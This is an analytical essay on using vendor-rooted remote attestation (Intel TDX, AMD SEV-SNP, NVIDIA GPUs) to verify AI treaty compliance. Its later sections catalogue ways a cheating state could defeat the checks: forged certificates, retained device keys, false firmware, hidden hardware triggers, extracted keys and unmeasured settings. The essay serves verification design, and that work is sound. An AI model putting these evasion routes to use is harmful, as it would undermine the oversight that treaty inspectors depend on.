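# Single-vendor roots of trust in AI treaty verification, and what happens when a vendor is compromised

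## What an attestation shows, and what a treaty would need from it

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check which software a computer has loaded. A chip in the computer takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key, and the distant party checks the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer. Cloud companies sell it to customers who do not want the companies' staff reading their data. In the last few years, researchers have asked whether rival states could use it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. No such agreement exists, but if one did, its inspectors would depend on keys that a few companies hold, chiefly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all of them American.

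Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. It claims that the site does only inference (running finished models to answer requests), and only on models that both sides have approved. A rival state wants proof, but the first state will not hand over the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its users' conversations. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) works from much the same case. The declaration there is a log of claims, each stating that a certain server produced outputs Y from model M on data X at a certain time. Sensitive items are replaced by hashes, which are short values computed from files. Anyone who holds a file can recompute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file.

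The literature calls the state that holds the machines the prover and the party that checks them the verifier.

### From loaded software to a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of all of them. In a typical TEE, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the keys in registers that no software can access. The hypervisor still allocates memory and devices and can observe the pattern of memory accesses, but it can read the data only as ciphertext.

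Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, which developers had to write specially. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Ordinary inference software can run inside one of these confidential virtual machines, which made TEEs practical for AI. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a matching mode with its own attestation, and the CPU and GPU can encrypt the traffic between them.

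Isolation by itself tells the verifier nothing, since a TEE would shelter a forbidden training run just as well as an approved model. The useful part is the measurement, a hash of what the chip loaded. On AMD's chips a separate security processor takes the virtual machine's starting memory page by page and folds each page into a running value, the launch digest (LD). Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule in slightly simplified form:

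$$LD := \mathrm{Hash}(LD \;\|\; \mathrm{Page} \;\|\; \mathrm{Metadata})$$

The double bar means "joined end to end". Each step uses the result of the previous one, so changing any page, or the order of the pages, changes the final value.

This digest covers only what the chip loads at launch. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* documents a set-up in which that means the operating system's kernel, a small initial file system and the command line that starts them. Model weights are loaded later, so the measured software has to check them. Usually, each stage measures the next before starting it. *RFC 9334*, the internet engineers' general architecture for attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes this as layered attestation. In the declared data centre, a small boot program would hold a list of the approved models' hashes and load only models that match.

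Much can go wrong at this step even if no one breaks the cryptography. Gloria Z gives the example of a model hash that does not specify the order of the values, or that the software checks too early in loading. Two models that behave quite differently could then share one hash.

The security processor then puts the measurement into a report, together with the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip, and settings such as whether the hypervisor may use debugging commands. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip. A chain of certificates links this key to the vendor's root certificate. Without that chain, the verifier could not tell whose key had signed the report.

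A report remains valid after it is issued, so the prover could start the approved software on Monday, save the report, and send copies of it for the rest of the week while the machine does other work. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request and accepts only a report that contains it. AMD's report has a 64-byte field whose contents the firmware copies in without interpreting. Edgeless Systems fills it with a hash of the nonce and the virtual machine's public key, which also ties the encrypted connection to the machine that made the report. The nonce shows that the report was signed after the request, but the measurement still describes the software as it was at launch. If an attacker takes over the running kernel an hour later, the measurement doesn't change.

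The verifier now has a report to compare with what it expected. It checks that

- the certificates lead to the vendor's root and the signature is valid,
- the nonce is the one it sent,
- the measurement equals the value for the agreed software,
- the settings forbid debugging and whatever else the parties have ruled out,
- the firmware is recent enough to include the fixes for known flaws.

In practice, a program does this work. Birkholz and colleagues call it the "Verifier", but "appraisal service" is a safer name because readers could confuse "Verifier" with the treaty party.

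The third check depends on earlier work, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it does what the treaty requires. Somebody has to read the source code, decide that it complies, build it, and get the same hash as the chip. That last step needs a build process that gives identical output every time, which according to Gloria Z is not yet the norm, and closed commercial inference software makes it harder.

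A report that passes every check supports only the claim that a chip whose key the vendor certified, running a known firmware version, launched this particular software and signed the report after the verifier sent its number. This is still very useful for the declared data centre, because the rival state learns that a server started the agreed inference program with its list of approved models, without seeing weights or conversations.

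### Accurate, within the rules, complete

A declaration must pass three tests, which Gloria Z sets out for the 10,000-GPU case. It must be accurate, meaning that the server did run model M and the log does not overstate the computing this took. The declared work must fall within the rules. The declaration must also be complete, with no significant amount of computing left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem almost identically, but splits completeness into undeclared work on known machines and machines that the verifier does not know about.

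Attestation helps most with the accuracy of a log. If the measured software writes the log itself, a verifier who trusts both the software and the chip can trust that the entries are true.

An attestation can partly verify compliance with the rules. It can establish that the server loaded a model from the approved list, or that every request passed through a safety filter. Determining whether the model belongs on that list requires evaluations, which a TEE can host but cannot replace. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used such hardware to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

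Attestation falls short on completeness, because the hypervisor that started the attested virtual machine can start a second one beside it without changing the first one's report. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which a chip would run only system software that records everything, so that the prover could not leave entries out, but nobody has shown that it works against a state. Although attestation passes the other two tests, a cheating state will choose whichever test it is most likely to get past, so a regime's chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest test, as the same paper points out.

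### Checking training and checking use

The example declaration makes two different kinds of claim. It states that the servers run approved models, and the word "only" implies that nobody trains anything there.

A check on training covers a finite project that produces a set of weights. A signed certificate could tie those weights to the code and data used to make them, and the verifier would learn a good deal about a model that the prover admits to having. Ruling out a secret training run is harder because it requires a negative claim about every machine on the site, which makes it a question of completeness. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months, and a verifier concerned only with activities on that scale can tolerate small errors in the accounts.

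A model can be used indefinitely after deployment, and even small-scale use can do damage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest securing the weights well enough to keep them from leaving a data centre, then closely monitoring that data centre. The measurement is also identical whether an approved model is drafting letters or running a covert influence campaign, so it does not show what the model is being used for. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats forbidden uses of approved models as the hardest violation to catch, and argues that a system able to catch them would also catch unapproved models and covert training.

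Attestation is therefore best suited to positive claims about use, such as "this answer came from this model, behind this filter." This is consistent with its current commercial use, which is private inference.

### From a dishonest cloud operator to a rival state

The commercial products are designed to protect a customer from an untrusted cloud provider. Powell lists what such a provider might do to a customer using AMD's chips: run a malicious hypervisor, attach a device that reads memory, misconfigure the platform, or start the customer's virtual machine from an altered image. The customer chose the software, knows what the measurement should be, and releases its secrets only after verifying the report. The customer does still trust the provider to keep the machine running, or in Powell's phrase to push "the run button", which is reasonable because a provider that refuses to run the customer's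 software loses the customer.

Under a treaty, this last assumption does not hold, because a prover who leaves the agreed software off on some servers and runs something else there is committing the violation the verifier is looking for. The party under inspection also owns the machines, and may have written the software and hold the secrets inside it. A cloud company can use cameras and locked cages to guard against a rogue technician, but under a treaty those safeguards would belong to the party being inspected.

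Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government acting together with all the companies on its territory. Such a prover can build a replica of the verification set-up, attack it in private for as long as it likes, and then use only the reliable attacks at the real site. It may also have influence over a vendor. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rival states will trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, since a verifier with the same resources would want to steal the prover's model weights.

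Scher and Thiergart wrote that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Gloria Z, who is generally hopeful about TEEs, observes that a company gains little by defending its product against such an adversary. Commercial demand will therefore pay for much of the engineering, but probably not for the last and hardest part.

One feature of the treaty setting does help the verifier. A state that cheats wants to go on looking compliant, so a single failed attempt can ruin it. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, whom the system deters as long as

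$$p \times C > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ the cost of getting caught and $G$ the expected gain from cheating. The defence need not be perfect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws a similar conclusion about hardware: the right standard is equipment that shows signs of tampering, as in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than equipment that nobody can tamper with.

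This relief helps more with seals and enclosures than with keys. Whoever holds a chip's signing key, or can get a false one certified, can produce valid reports about any software without possessing the chip, and so without breaking a seal. If nothing else at the site reveals the forgery, $p$ is close to zero and the inequality fails, however large $C$ may be.

### Why the question is live in 2026, and three answers to it

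On 25 September 2026, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). Neither is an agreement to limit anything. Engineers and people who study arms control are calling for the tools that a limit would need, as in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while Washington was asking for seven.

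*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, states would install purpose-built verification hardware and set up a data centre that both sides have checked. That would involve much more than reading the reports that vendors' chips already sign.

Proposals differ on how much to trust those reports. One approach is to rely on the vendors' keys, using audits, open designs and years of attack testing to improve the confidential computing that companies already sell. A second is to spread trust over several roots, so that a false attestation would need the help of more than one vendor or state. A third is to do without mutually trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes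 recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and check it in a separate, secure facility.

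## How the Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chains work, and where each can fail

The choice between these approaches depends on what a vendor, or a thief with the vendor's keys, could forge. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all burn a secret into each chip's fuses, tiny elements that can change state only once, and each company controls the root certificate at the other end of its chain. They differ in where the signing key sits, how the chip derives it, and whether the company keeps a copy.

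### Intel: two enclaves between the virtual machine and the root

TDX reuses the attestation machinery of SGX, whose protected programs Intel calls enclaves. A virtual machine under TDX cannot sign anything that an outsider could check, so it needs help from two enclaves on the same computer. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a Greek security company's study of Google's cloud, traces the steps:

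1. The virtual machine runs an instruction that makes the processor write a report. It contains the measurements and 64 bytes of the virtual machine's choosing, such as the verifier's nonce. Only software on the same machine can check this report.
2. The quoting enclave, a small program that Intel has signed, converts the report into a "quote" and signs it with an attestation key.
3. The provisioning certification enclave signs that attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is specific to the processor.
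4. An Intel certificate authority certifies the PCK, and Intel's root certifies the authority.

An SGX enclave's report goes through the same steps. The verifier receives the quote, the signed attestation key and the certificates, then follows the signatures up to the root.

This chain relies on two secrets in the fuses. Intel keeps a copy of one, the Root Provisioning Key, in a hardware security module (a hardened device for storing keys). According to CENSUS, Intel never stores the other, the Root Seal Key. The quoting enclave signs quotes with an attestation key derived from the Root Seal Key, so Intel should be unable to compute that attestation key.

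This protects the verifier less than it seems to, because Intel can forge quotes without the processor's attestation key. CENSUS says that only Intel can access the private half of the PCK, but also that an enclave on the machine signs with it. Both statements could be roughly right if Intel and the enclave derive the same key from the provisioning secret they share. In any case, CENSUS concludes that Intel could use the PCK to sign other attestation keys. Intel would generate a new attestation key, sign it with the PCK of a real processor, and issue quotes in that processor's name. CENSUS therefore advises customers to check the measurements themselves rather than rely on an attestation service's verdict. This helps if the service is careless, but not against a forger, who would fill in the measurements the customer expects.

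The fuses hold both secrets encrypted, but all processors of the same microarchitecture share the 128-bit key that encrypts them. Someone who learned that key from one processor could therefore decrypt the secrets of any other processor of that design if they could read its fuses.

The quote also contains a hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from each other. CENSUS rebuilt the quoting enclave from its source code and got the same hash as Intel's version. In April 2025 it found no way to do this for the TDX module, so a verifier could tell which module was running but had to trust Intel about what the module did. The field that should identify the module's signer was empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel itself is the signer.

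Intel's Provisioning Certification Service publishes the certificates, the revocation lists and the status of each firmware version. A verifier can use these to appraise a quote on its own computers, or it can send the quote to Intel Trust Authority, an online appraisal service that returns a signed verdict.

### AMD: a new key for each firmware version

AMD's chain is shorter, because the security processor, which runs its own firmware, signs the report directly with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). An intermediate key, the ASK, certifies the VCEKs of one product family, and AMD's root key, the ARK, certifies the ASK (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The verifier downloads these certificates from AMD's Key Distribution Service, which also publishes the revocation list. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because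 an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a false one.

AMD's earlier chips signed attestation reports with a key that never changed. An attacker could load an old firmware version with a known flaw, use the flaw to take the key, and then sign reports that claimed the chip was running the newest firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how the VCEK, a signing key that depends on the firmware version, is meant to prevent this.

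The process starts with the BootROM, the first code that the security processor runs, which AMD builds into the chip and cannot change afterwards. Only the BootROM should be able to read the root seed $S$. Firmware versions have numbers from 0 to 255, and the BootROM computes a chain of values from the top down:

$$T_{255} = S, \qquad T_{i-1} = \mathrm{Hash}(T_i)$$

$T_v$ is the seed after $255 - v$ rounds of hashing, so newer versions are fewer rounds away from the seed. Before the chip starts firmware version $v$, the BootROM gives that firmware $T_{v-1}$ and a value computed from $T_v$. It then locks the seed and erases everything above $T_v$.

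Suppose version 7 has a flaw that AMD repairs in version 8. An attacker who takes over version 7 can get the secrets the chip gave it. To sign as version 8, the attacker would need $T_8$. Since $T_7$ is the hash of $T_8$, getting $T_8$ from it would require running the hash backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Once verifiers refuse reports from versions below 8, the stolen keys are useless.

AMD deliberately made the computation easy in the other direction. A chip with version 8 can derive the secrets for version 7 and continue signing as version 7 while the Key Distribution Service prepares the new certificates. On Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have their own version number. The derivation repeats for each layer in turn, so the final key depends on all three.

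The hash chain gives no protection once someone has the seed. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from Milan chips using only software and could then forge reports for any firmware version. They also point out that AMD has published nothing about how it protects the seed inside the chip.

AMD probably keeps these seeds, or other secrets from which it can derive the keys. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states that TEE makers in general know either the attestation key or the secret behind it. AMD's certificate service suggests that this is true of AMD. A verifier sends the service a chip's identifier and a set of firmware versions and receives the matching certificate, without the chip being involved. Three layers with 256 versions each allow $256^3$, or almost 17 million, different keys per chip, and AMD is unlikely to have computed them all before it shipped the chip.

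AMD keeps the seeds for an alternative key, the VLEK, which it offers to cloud providers that don't want to reveal which chip a customer is using. A VLEK certificate contains no chip identifier, so a treaty verifier that needs to count machines would have to insist on the VCEK.

### NVIDIA: why the GPU needs a CPU's help

An NVIDIA GPU has its own root of trust and its own private signing key, which NVIDIA says is stored in the GPU's fuses and never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the GPU starts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and that the hardware prevents anyone from changing the firmware until the next reset.

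The GPU's attestation report contains hashes of the firmware in its memory chip, the state of its fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads. CENSUS points out that the report does not cover the driver itself. It also does not identify the AI model that the GPU is training or running. A valid report therefore shows that a genuine GPU is running known firmware, but the GPU could still be training a forbidden model.

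The driver is ordinary software on the CPU that sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. The session keys are in the CPU's memory. To keep the operator from reading those keys or replacing the driver, NVIDIA requires the driver to run in a confidential virtual machine, under Intel TDX or AMD's SEV (preferably SEV-SNP). This virtual machine requests the GPU's report and passes it on. The CPU's attestation covers the driver and the program that feeds the GPU, if the measured software checks whatever it loads later.

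The verifier also needs to know that the two reports come from the same machine. In its tests, CENSUS tied an encrypted connection to the TDX quote, much as Edgeless Systems does with AMD's report, and received the GPU's result over that connection. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Manifold Labs and Intel, describes a system that instead ties the GPU's report to the quote through the field for the virtual machine's own data. The system repeats the whole procedure about every 72 minutes with a new nonce. In both designs, someone who can forge the CPU's report can attach a genuine GPU report to it.

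NVIDIA operates three online services that a verifier can use to check the GPU's report. One publishes the expected firmware measurements, and another reports whether a certificate is still valid. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), compares the GPU's measurements with the expected ones and returns a signed token with the result. A verifier could do the comparison without NRAS, but it would still need the expected measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA.

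It is less clear whether NVIDIA keeps copies of its GPUs' keys than it is for Intel and AMD with their CPUs. NVIDIA's assurance that software never has access to the key applies to the finished GPU. A copy could exist if factory equipment generated the key before fusing it into the chip, but a key generated inside the GPU might never have left it. Sakurai's statement about vendors concerns CPUs, so it doesn't establish whether NVIDIA keeps copies.

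### Attestation across many GPUs

Large models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, but when CENSUS ran its tests in early 2025, the driver and firmware did not yet support direct transfers between GPUs in confidential computing mode. Papers that call attestation across several GPUs unavailable describe roughly the situation at that time and are now out of date.

NVIDIA first added a mode called Protected PCIe for its Hopper generation, the H100 and H200. According to NVIDIA, it places eight GPUs and the four switches between them under one confidential virtual machine, and attests the GPUs and switches. To preserve performance, it leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, so that traffic is exposed to a prover with access to the machines.

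In the Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300 support encrypted NVLink among up to eight GPUs. The feature arrived later than the hardware. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and a reply promised support in a later release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all GPUs on a host to belong to the same confidential virtual machine, so a supported set-up has no GPUs left over for other work. This is a condition of NVIDIA's support, and the hardware may not enforce it.

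The newest generation, Rubin, extends protection to an entire rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported in June that the racks were entering volume production, with systems for customers due in the autumn. The CPUs in these racks are NVIDIA's own, so a verifier may no longer get a report from Intel or AMD alongside NVIDIA's.

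The rack-scale claims come from the vendor. Its engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a solution for several connected machines in the abstract of a conference talk, but they list among the open problems how to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that nobody can swap one component for another or pass off a report from a component elsewhere. The declared data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need about 139 of these racks, and its verifier would have to be sure that each report came from a component in the rack it was supposed to describe.

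### Who controls each step

| | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the device secret | Two keys, fused during manufacture | Root seed, fused during manufacture; generator unclear | Signing key, fused during manufacture; generator unclear |
| Copies outside the chip | Intel keeps the provisioning key but, according to CENSUS, not the seal key | AMD keeps the VLEK seeds and probably the root seeds | Unclear |
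| Certifies the keys | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Signs the firmware | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Publishes revocations | Intel's Provisioning Certification Service | AMD's Key Distribution Service | NVIDIA's certificate status service |
| Main gap in the public record | How to rebuild the TDX module and get the same hash (as of April 2025) | How the chip protects the root seed | Whether NVIDIA could recreate a GPU's key |

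In each chain, one company certifies the keys, signs the firmware and decides which keys to revoke. Asad and colleagues say that users of AMD's system exchange trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one, and the same applies to Intel and NVIDIA. A state that discovered a compromised chip would have to report it to the vendor and wait for the vendor to publish the revocation, which Sakurai warns may take time.

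### Six kinds of vendor compromise

A vendor might take part in a forgery willingly or on its government's orders, or it might not know that someone has stolen a key or found a flaw. The damage depends mainly on what the forger has obtained.

**Misuse of a certificate-signing key.** A forger who can use a certificate-signing key can invent any number of chips. The forger generates a key pair on any computer, signs a certificate saying it belongs to a genuine processor with current firmware, and can then produce any report. AMD's ASK would allow this for one product family. The family's genuine chips would still work, but the verifier could no longer tell them from the invented ones, so all of their attestations would become doubtful. The forgery may leave a trace, because an invented chip's identifier is missing from delivery records, and a false certificate for an existing chip conflicts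 with the real one.

**Retained device secrets.** If the vendor has a copy of a chip's secret, it can sign as that chip, under the chip's real certificate. On AMD's chips, the forged signature would come from the same key as a genuine one. On Intel's, the forger would have the PCK but not the Root Seal Key, so it would have to introduce a new attestation key. A verifier that had recorded the old key might notice, although routine updates also change these keys. The forger could impersonate one chip or every chip in the vendor's database. New firmware wouldn't solve the problem, because the chip derives its new keys from the same fuses.

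**Misuse of a firmware-signing key** lets a forger run false firmware on real chips. The false firmware can report any measurement and may also read the memory it should protect. AMD's hash chain doesn't prevent this, because it only stops old firmware from signing as new, and the forger can give the false firmware a current version number. AMD's report contains version numbers for its firmware but no hashes, so the verifier would see nothing unusual. Intel's quote contains a hash of the TDX module, which would expose a false module unless a false quoting enclave inserted the hash that the verifier expects. NVIDIA's report also contains hashes, but the reference values to compare them with come from NVIDIA. The forgery affects only machines that have the false firmware installed, but a prover could install it on all of its own machines.

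An accidental firmware bug has much the same effect on every machine running that version, for anyone who discovers it. AMD's hash chain does help in that case, because AMD can release a fix and verifiers can refuse keys from the older firmware.

**A hidden hardware function.** The chip might contain a circuit that releases a key or skips a check when it receives a secret signal. According to Asad and colleagues, users of AMD's chips take it on trust that no such backdoor exists. Anyone who knew the signal could forge whatever the circuit allowed, up to complete reports with any content. Every chip made to the altered design would contain the circuit, and a firmware update could not remove it.

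**Extraction of one device's key.** An attacker may be able to extract a key from a single chip without the vendor's help. Intel's systems hold the attestation key in main memory, and according to Sakurai an attacker with physical access can extract it from there. The attacker can then sign any number of reports, but all in the name of that one chip. If the verifier checks that no identifier appears twice, a prover needs a separate extraction for each declared CPU, but may not need one for each declared GPU. With a forged CPU report, the prover could run whatever it liked on a server's eight GPUs and attach their genuine reports, which don't identify the model. Covering the 10,000 GPUs would then take false CPU reports from only 1,250 such servers. How much the need for separate extractions limits a state depends on the method. A software attack that works on one chip probably works on all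 others of the same type, while a laboratory attack may take days for each.

**An online service that gives false verdicts or is withdrawn.** A service such as NRAS or Intel Trust Authority could return a favourable verdict on a report that should fail. The false verdict could deceive every verifier that relies on the service, or only one that the vendor has singled out. A treaty body could avoid this by appraising the reports itself, but the vendor could still give it false reference values or leave a compromised chip off the revocation list. The treaty body would also need software to read each vendor's format. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrustMee* that in existing appraisal frameworks, a bug or backdoor in the component for one platform can corrupt the results for every other platform.

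A vendor's withdrawal does not make forgery possible, but it can stop verification. In the system of Patidar and colleagues, a machine receives work only after Intel Trust Authority has confirmed its latest quote, so interrupting that service would affect every machine within a little over an hour. A verifier with stored certificates could continue for longer, but it would run into trouble at the next firmware update. AMD's chips, for example, sign with new keys after an update, and only AMD can certify those keys. The verifier would then have to choose between accepting firmware with known flaws and accepting signatures that it cannot trace to a root.

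## The case for relying on the vendors' keys

Many people accept the vendors' keys for lesser purposes, though hardly anyone argues that rival states should rest a treaty on them alone. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) relies on them when one organisation tests another's AI model, and assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against their users. OpenMined supplied the software for those tests and is working with NIST, the American standards agency, on secure evaluations that would inform voluntary standards.

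Support is weaker among people who write about treaties. Gloria Z defends TEEs for this purpose at length but calls the vendors' role as root of trust the "biggest question" and lists it among the problems with no settled design. Baker and colleagues treat the security features in AI chips as one of six layers of verification and name untrusted suppliers among that layer's severe security problems. Ansari thinks that commercial attestation needs only engineering work but that attestation able to withstand a hostile state still needs research.

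The full argument therefore has to be put together from the work of several writers, none of whom endorses all of it. The argument starts with the hardware states already have.

### Existing chips and paying customers

A treaty signed in the next few years would apply to chips already in data centres or on order. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to build new governance functions into AI chips, and that the chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. A treaty that waited for these chips could start working between about 2032 and 2034. By then, Ansari warns, advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies, and states would have less leverage over what goes into a chip. Attestation, by contrast, is already in products on sale, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent all rent out confidential virtual machines.

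Customers also pay to improve the technology. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have designed AI services around TEEs, and they promise users that even the company cannot read their requests. To make that promise believable, they have to publish enough for outsiders to check it. The user's app asks the server for an attestation, compares the software measurement in it with the published releases, and only then sends the message. Gloria Z points out that a treaty inspector would do almost the same thing. The parties could add a tamper-evident log or a safety filter to the inference software and inspect that software through a system companies already maintain for their own reasons.

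Publishing software releases makes some kinds of cheating harder. A company that wanted to spy on one user would have to send that user's requests to a machine with altered software. If apps accept only releases that appear in a public log, they will reject the altered software unless the company publishes it. Trask and colleagues argue similarly that a cloud company can't vary the vendors' closed firmware to target a victim, because every customer gets the same firmware. This is less reassuring under a treaty, because a prover that could use the vendor's firmware-signing key would put false firmware only on its own machines.

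The commercial argument is strongest for ordinary engineering faults, which could affect any customer, and weaker for routine maintenance. Gloria Z expects an attacker to look first for updates that nobody installed, revocations that nobody read, and programs that only check that a signature is present when they should compare hashes.

### What the measurement has to cover

Even a sound root proves little if the verifier cannot tell what the measured software will do. This is hard partly because a program's behaviour depends on more than its code. Suppose the agreed inference program reads a setting when it starts and skips the safety filter if the setting is "off". If the chip measures the program but not the setting, the prover can switch off the filter and still send a genuine report with the expected measurement, without stealing a key or finding a flaw in the chip.

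This is a problem of measurement coverage, meaning whether the measurement includes everything that affects how the software behaves. It is separate from the completeness gap, which concerns computing that no attestation describes. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system and, according to Gloria Z, heavily emphasized coverage gaps as a source of vulnerabilities. These gaps can come from feature flags, environment variables or the arguments passed to a program at startup. Gloria Z considers them perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

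Tinfoil's design shows how to close some of these gaps. The command line that starts the virtual machine commits to the contents of a configuration file. The chip measures the command line, so changing a setting changes the measurement. The first program to run then enforces the configuration, collects attestations from the GPUs, and adds the results to the report. Designers of private-inference services also leave out remote login, command shells and package managers, because anyone who got in could use them to change the running system after the chip had measured it.

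### Getting the same hash from the source code

To link the approved source code to the chip's measurement, the verifier has to rebuild the program and get the same hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Ordinary build tools often insert the time or the names of folders on the developer's computer, or add files in whatever order the disk returns them. Any such difference changes the hash, and the verifier can't tell from the hash where the difference is.

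Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to reproduce 115 TEE deployments, most of them for Intel's SGX. They could not proceed with 88 because the source code, a reference to compare with, or both had not been published. The researchers built 25 of the other 27 but got the right measurement for only 10. Three of those 10 needed information that the developers had not made public. For Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, this was the name of the folder in which Microsoft built the program.

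Some of the failures came from deliberate choices. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private contracts, contains a signature made with an undisclosed key, so outsiders cannot recreate it. Ten of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said reproducibility was not a priority or they had not considered it.

These results describe common practice, much of it in small projects and academic prototypes, and a treaty could require better. Projects that used tools designed to pin every dependency were reproducible more often, at about 43%, but there were only seven of them. Trask and colleagues say they build every layer above the vendor's firmware reproducibly from public source code. Each participant can rebuild the software or choose someone to do it, and one honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing the mismatch. This suits rival states because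 neither has to trust the other's computers.

The available shortcuts would suit them less. A service such as GitHub Actions can build the program and certify the result, but the verifier must trust the American company that runs it. Wilde and colleagues also mention a proposal to build software inside a TEE, which would attest to the finished file. If the TEE came from the same vendor, the verifier would be relying on that vendor's root for a claim it wanted to check independently.

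Companies may also refuse to publish their inference code. Trask and colleagues let a model's owner hide parts of it, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out of the TEE. This restriction protects an evaluator's secrets, but a treaty verifier would need a different list of functions, because code that sends nothing out could still be training a model.

### The price of doing without a vendor's signature

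A cryptographic proof could replace the vendor's signature for some claims. The prover computes a proof that a certain output came from a model with a certain hash, and anyone can check it without trusting a chip. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the weights. These proofs have required too much computation for routine use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

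Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters. That comes to 15 to 24 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word), so proving a 1,000-token answer would take 15 to 24 seconds. Per parameter, Sable is at least 40 times faster than zkLLM, though this is partly due to a better GPU, and Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. The paper also cites a rival system, FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token on an H100 GPU.

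A rough estimate shows how this compares with simply running the model. Inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, and a GPU of this class can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the minimum time is 0.002 picoseconds. Then

$$\frac{0.56}{0.002} = 280.$$

GPUs rarely reach full speed, which might bring the factor down to about a hundred. Even then, proving everything the declared data centre does with its 10,000 GPUs would take about a million more. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of confidential mode on a GPU at less than 5%.

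This advantage exists in 2026 but may not last as long as a treaty would. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's summary of a talk, reports that the time to prove one token from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds in three years. The parties could also check only random samples of the work, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose, which would take far less computation than a full proof.

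### Reputation and the standard of nuclear safeguards

Defenders of the vendors' keys can also appeal to the vendors' self-interest. The root key behind a treaty's attestations would be the one every commercial customer relies on. Forging reports for one government would therefore put a vendor's entire business at risk, because every other customer would have reason to leave if the forgery became known. This argument assumes that somebody would notice the forgery and that the vendor could refuse its own government, and neither is certain.

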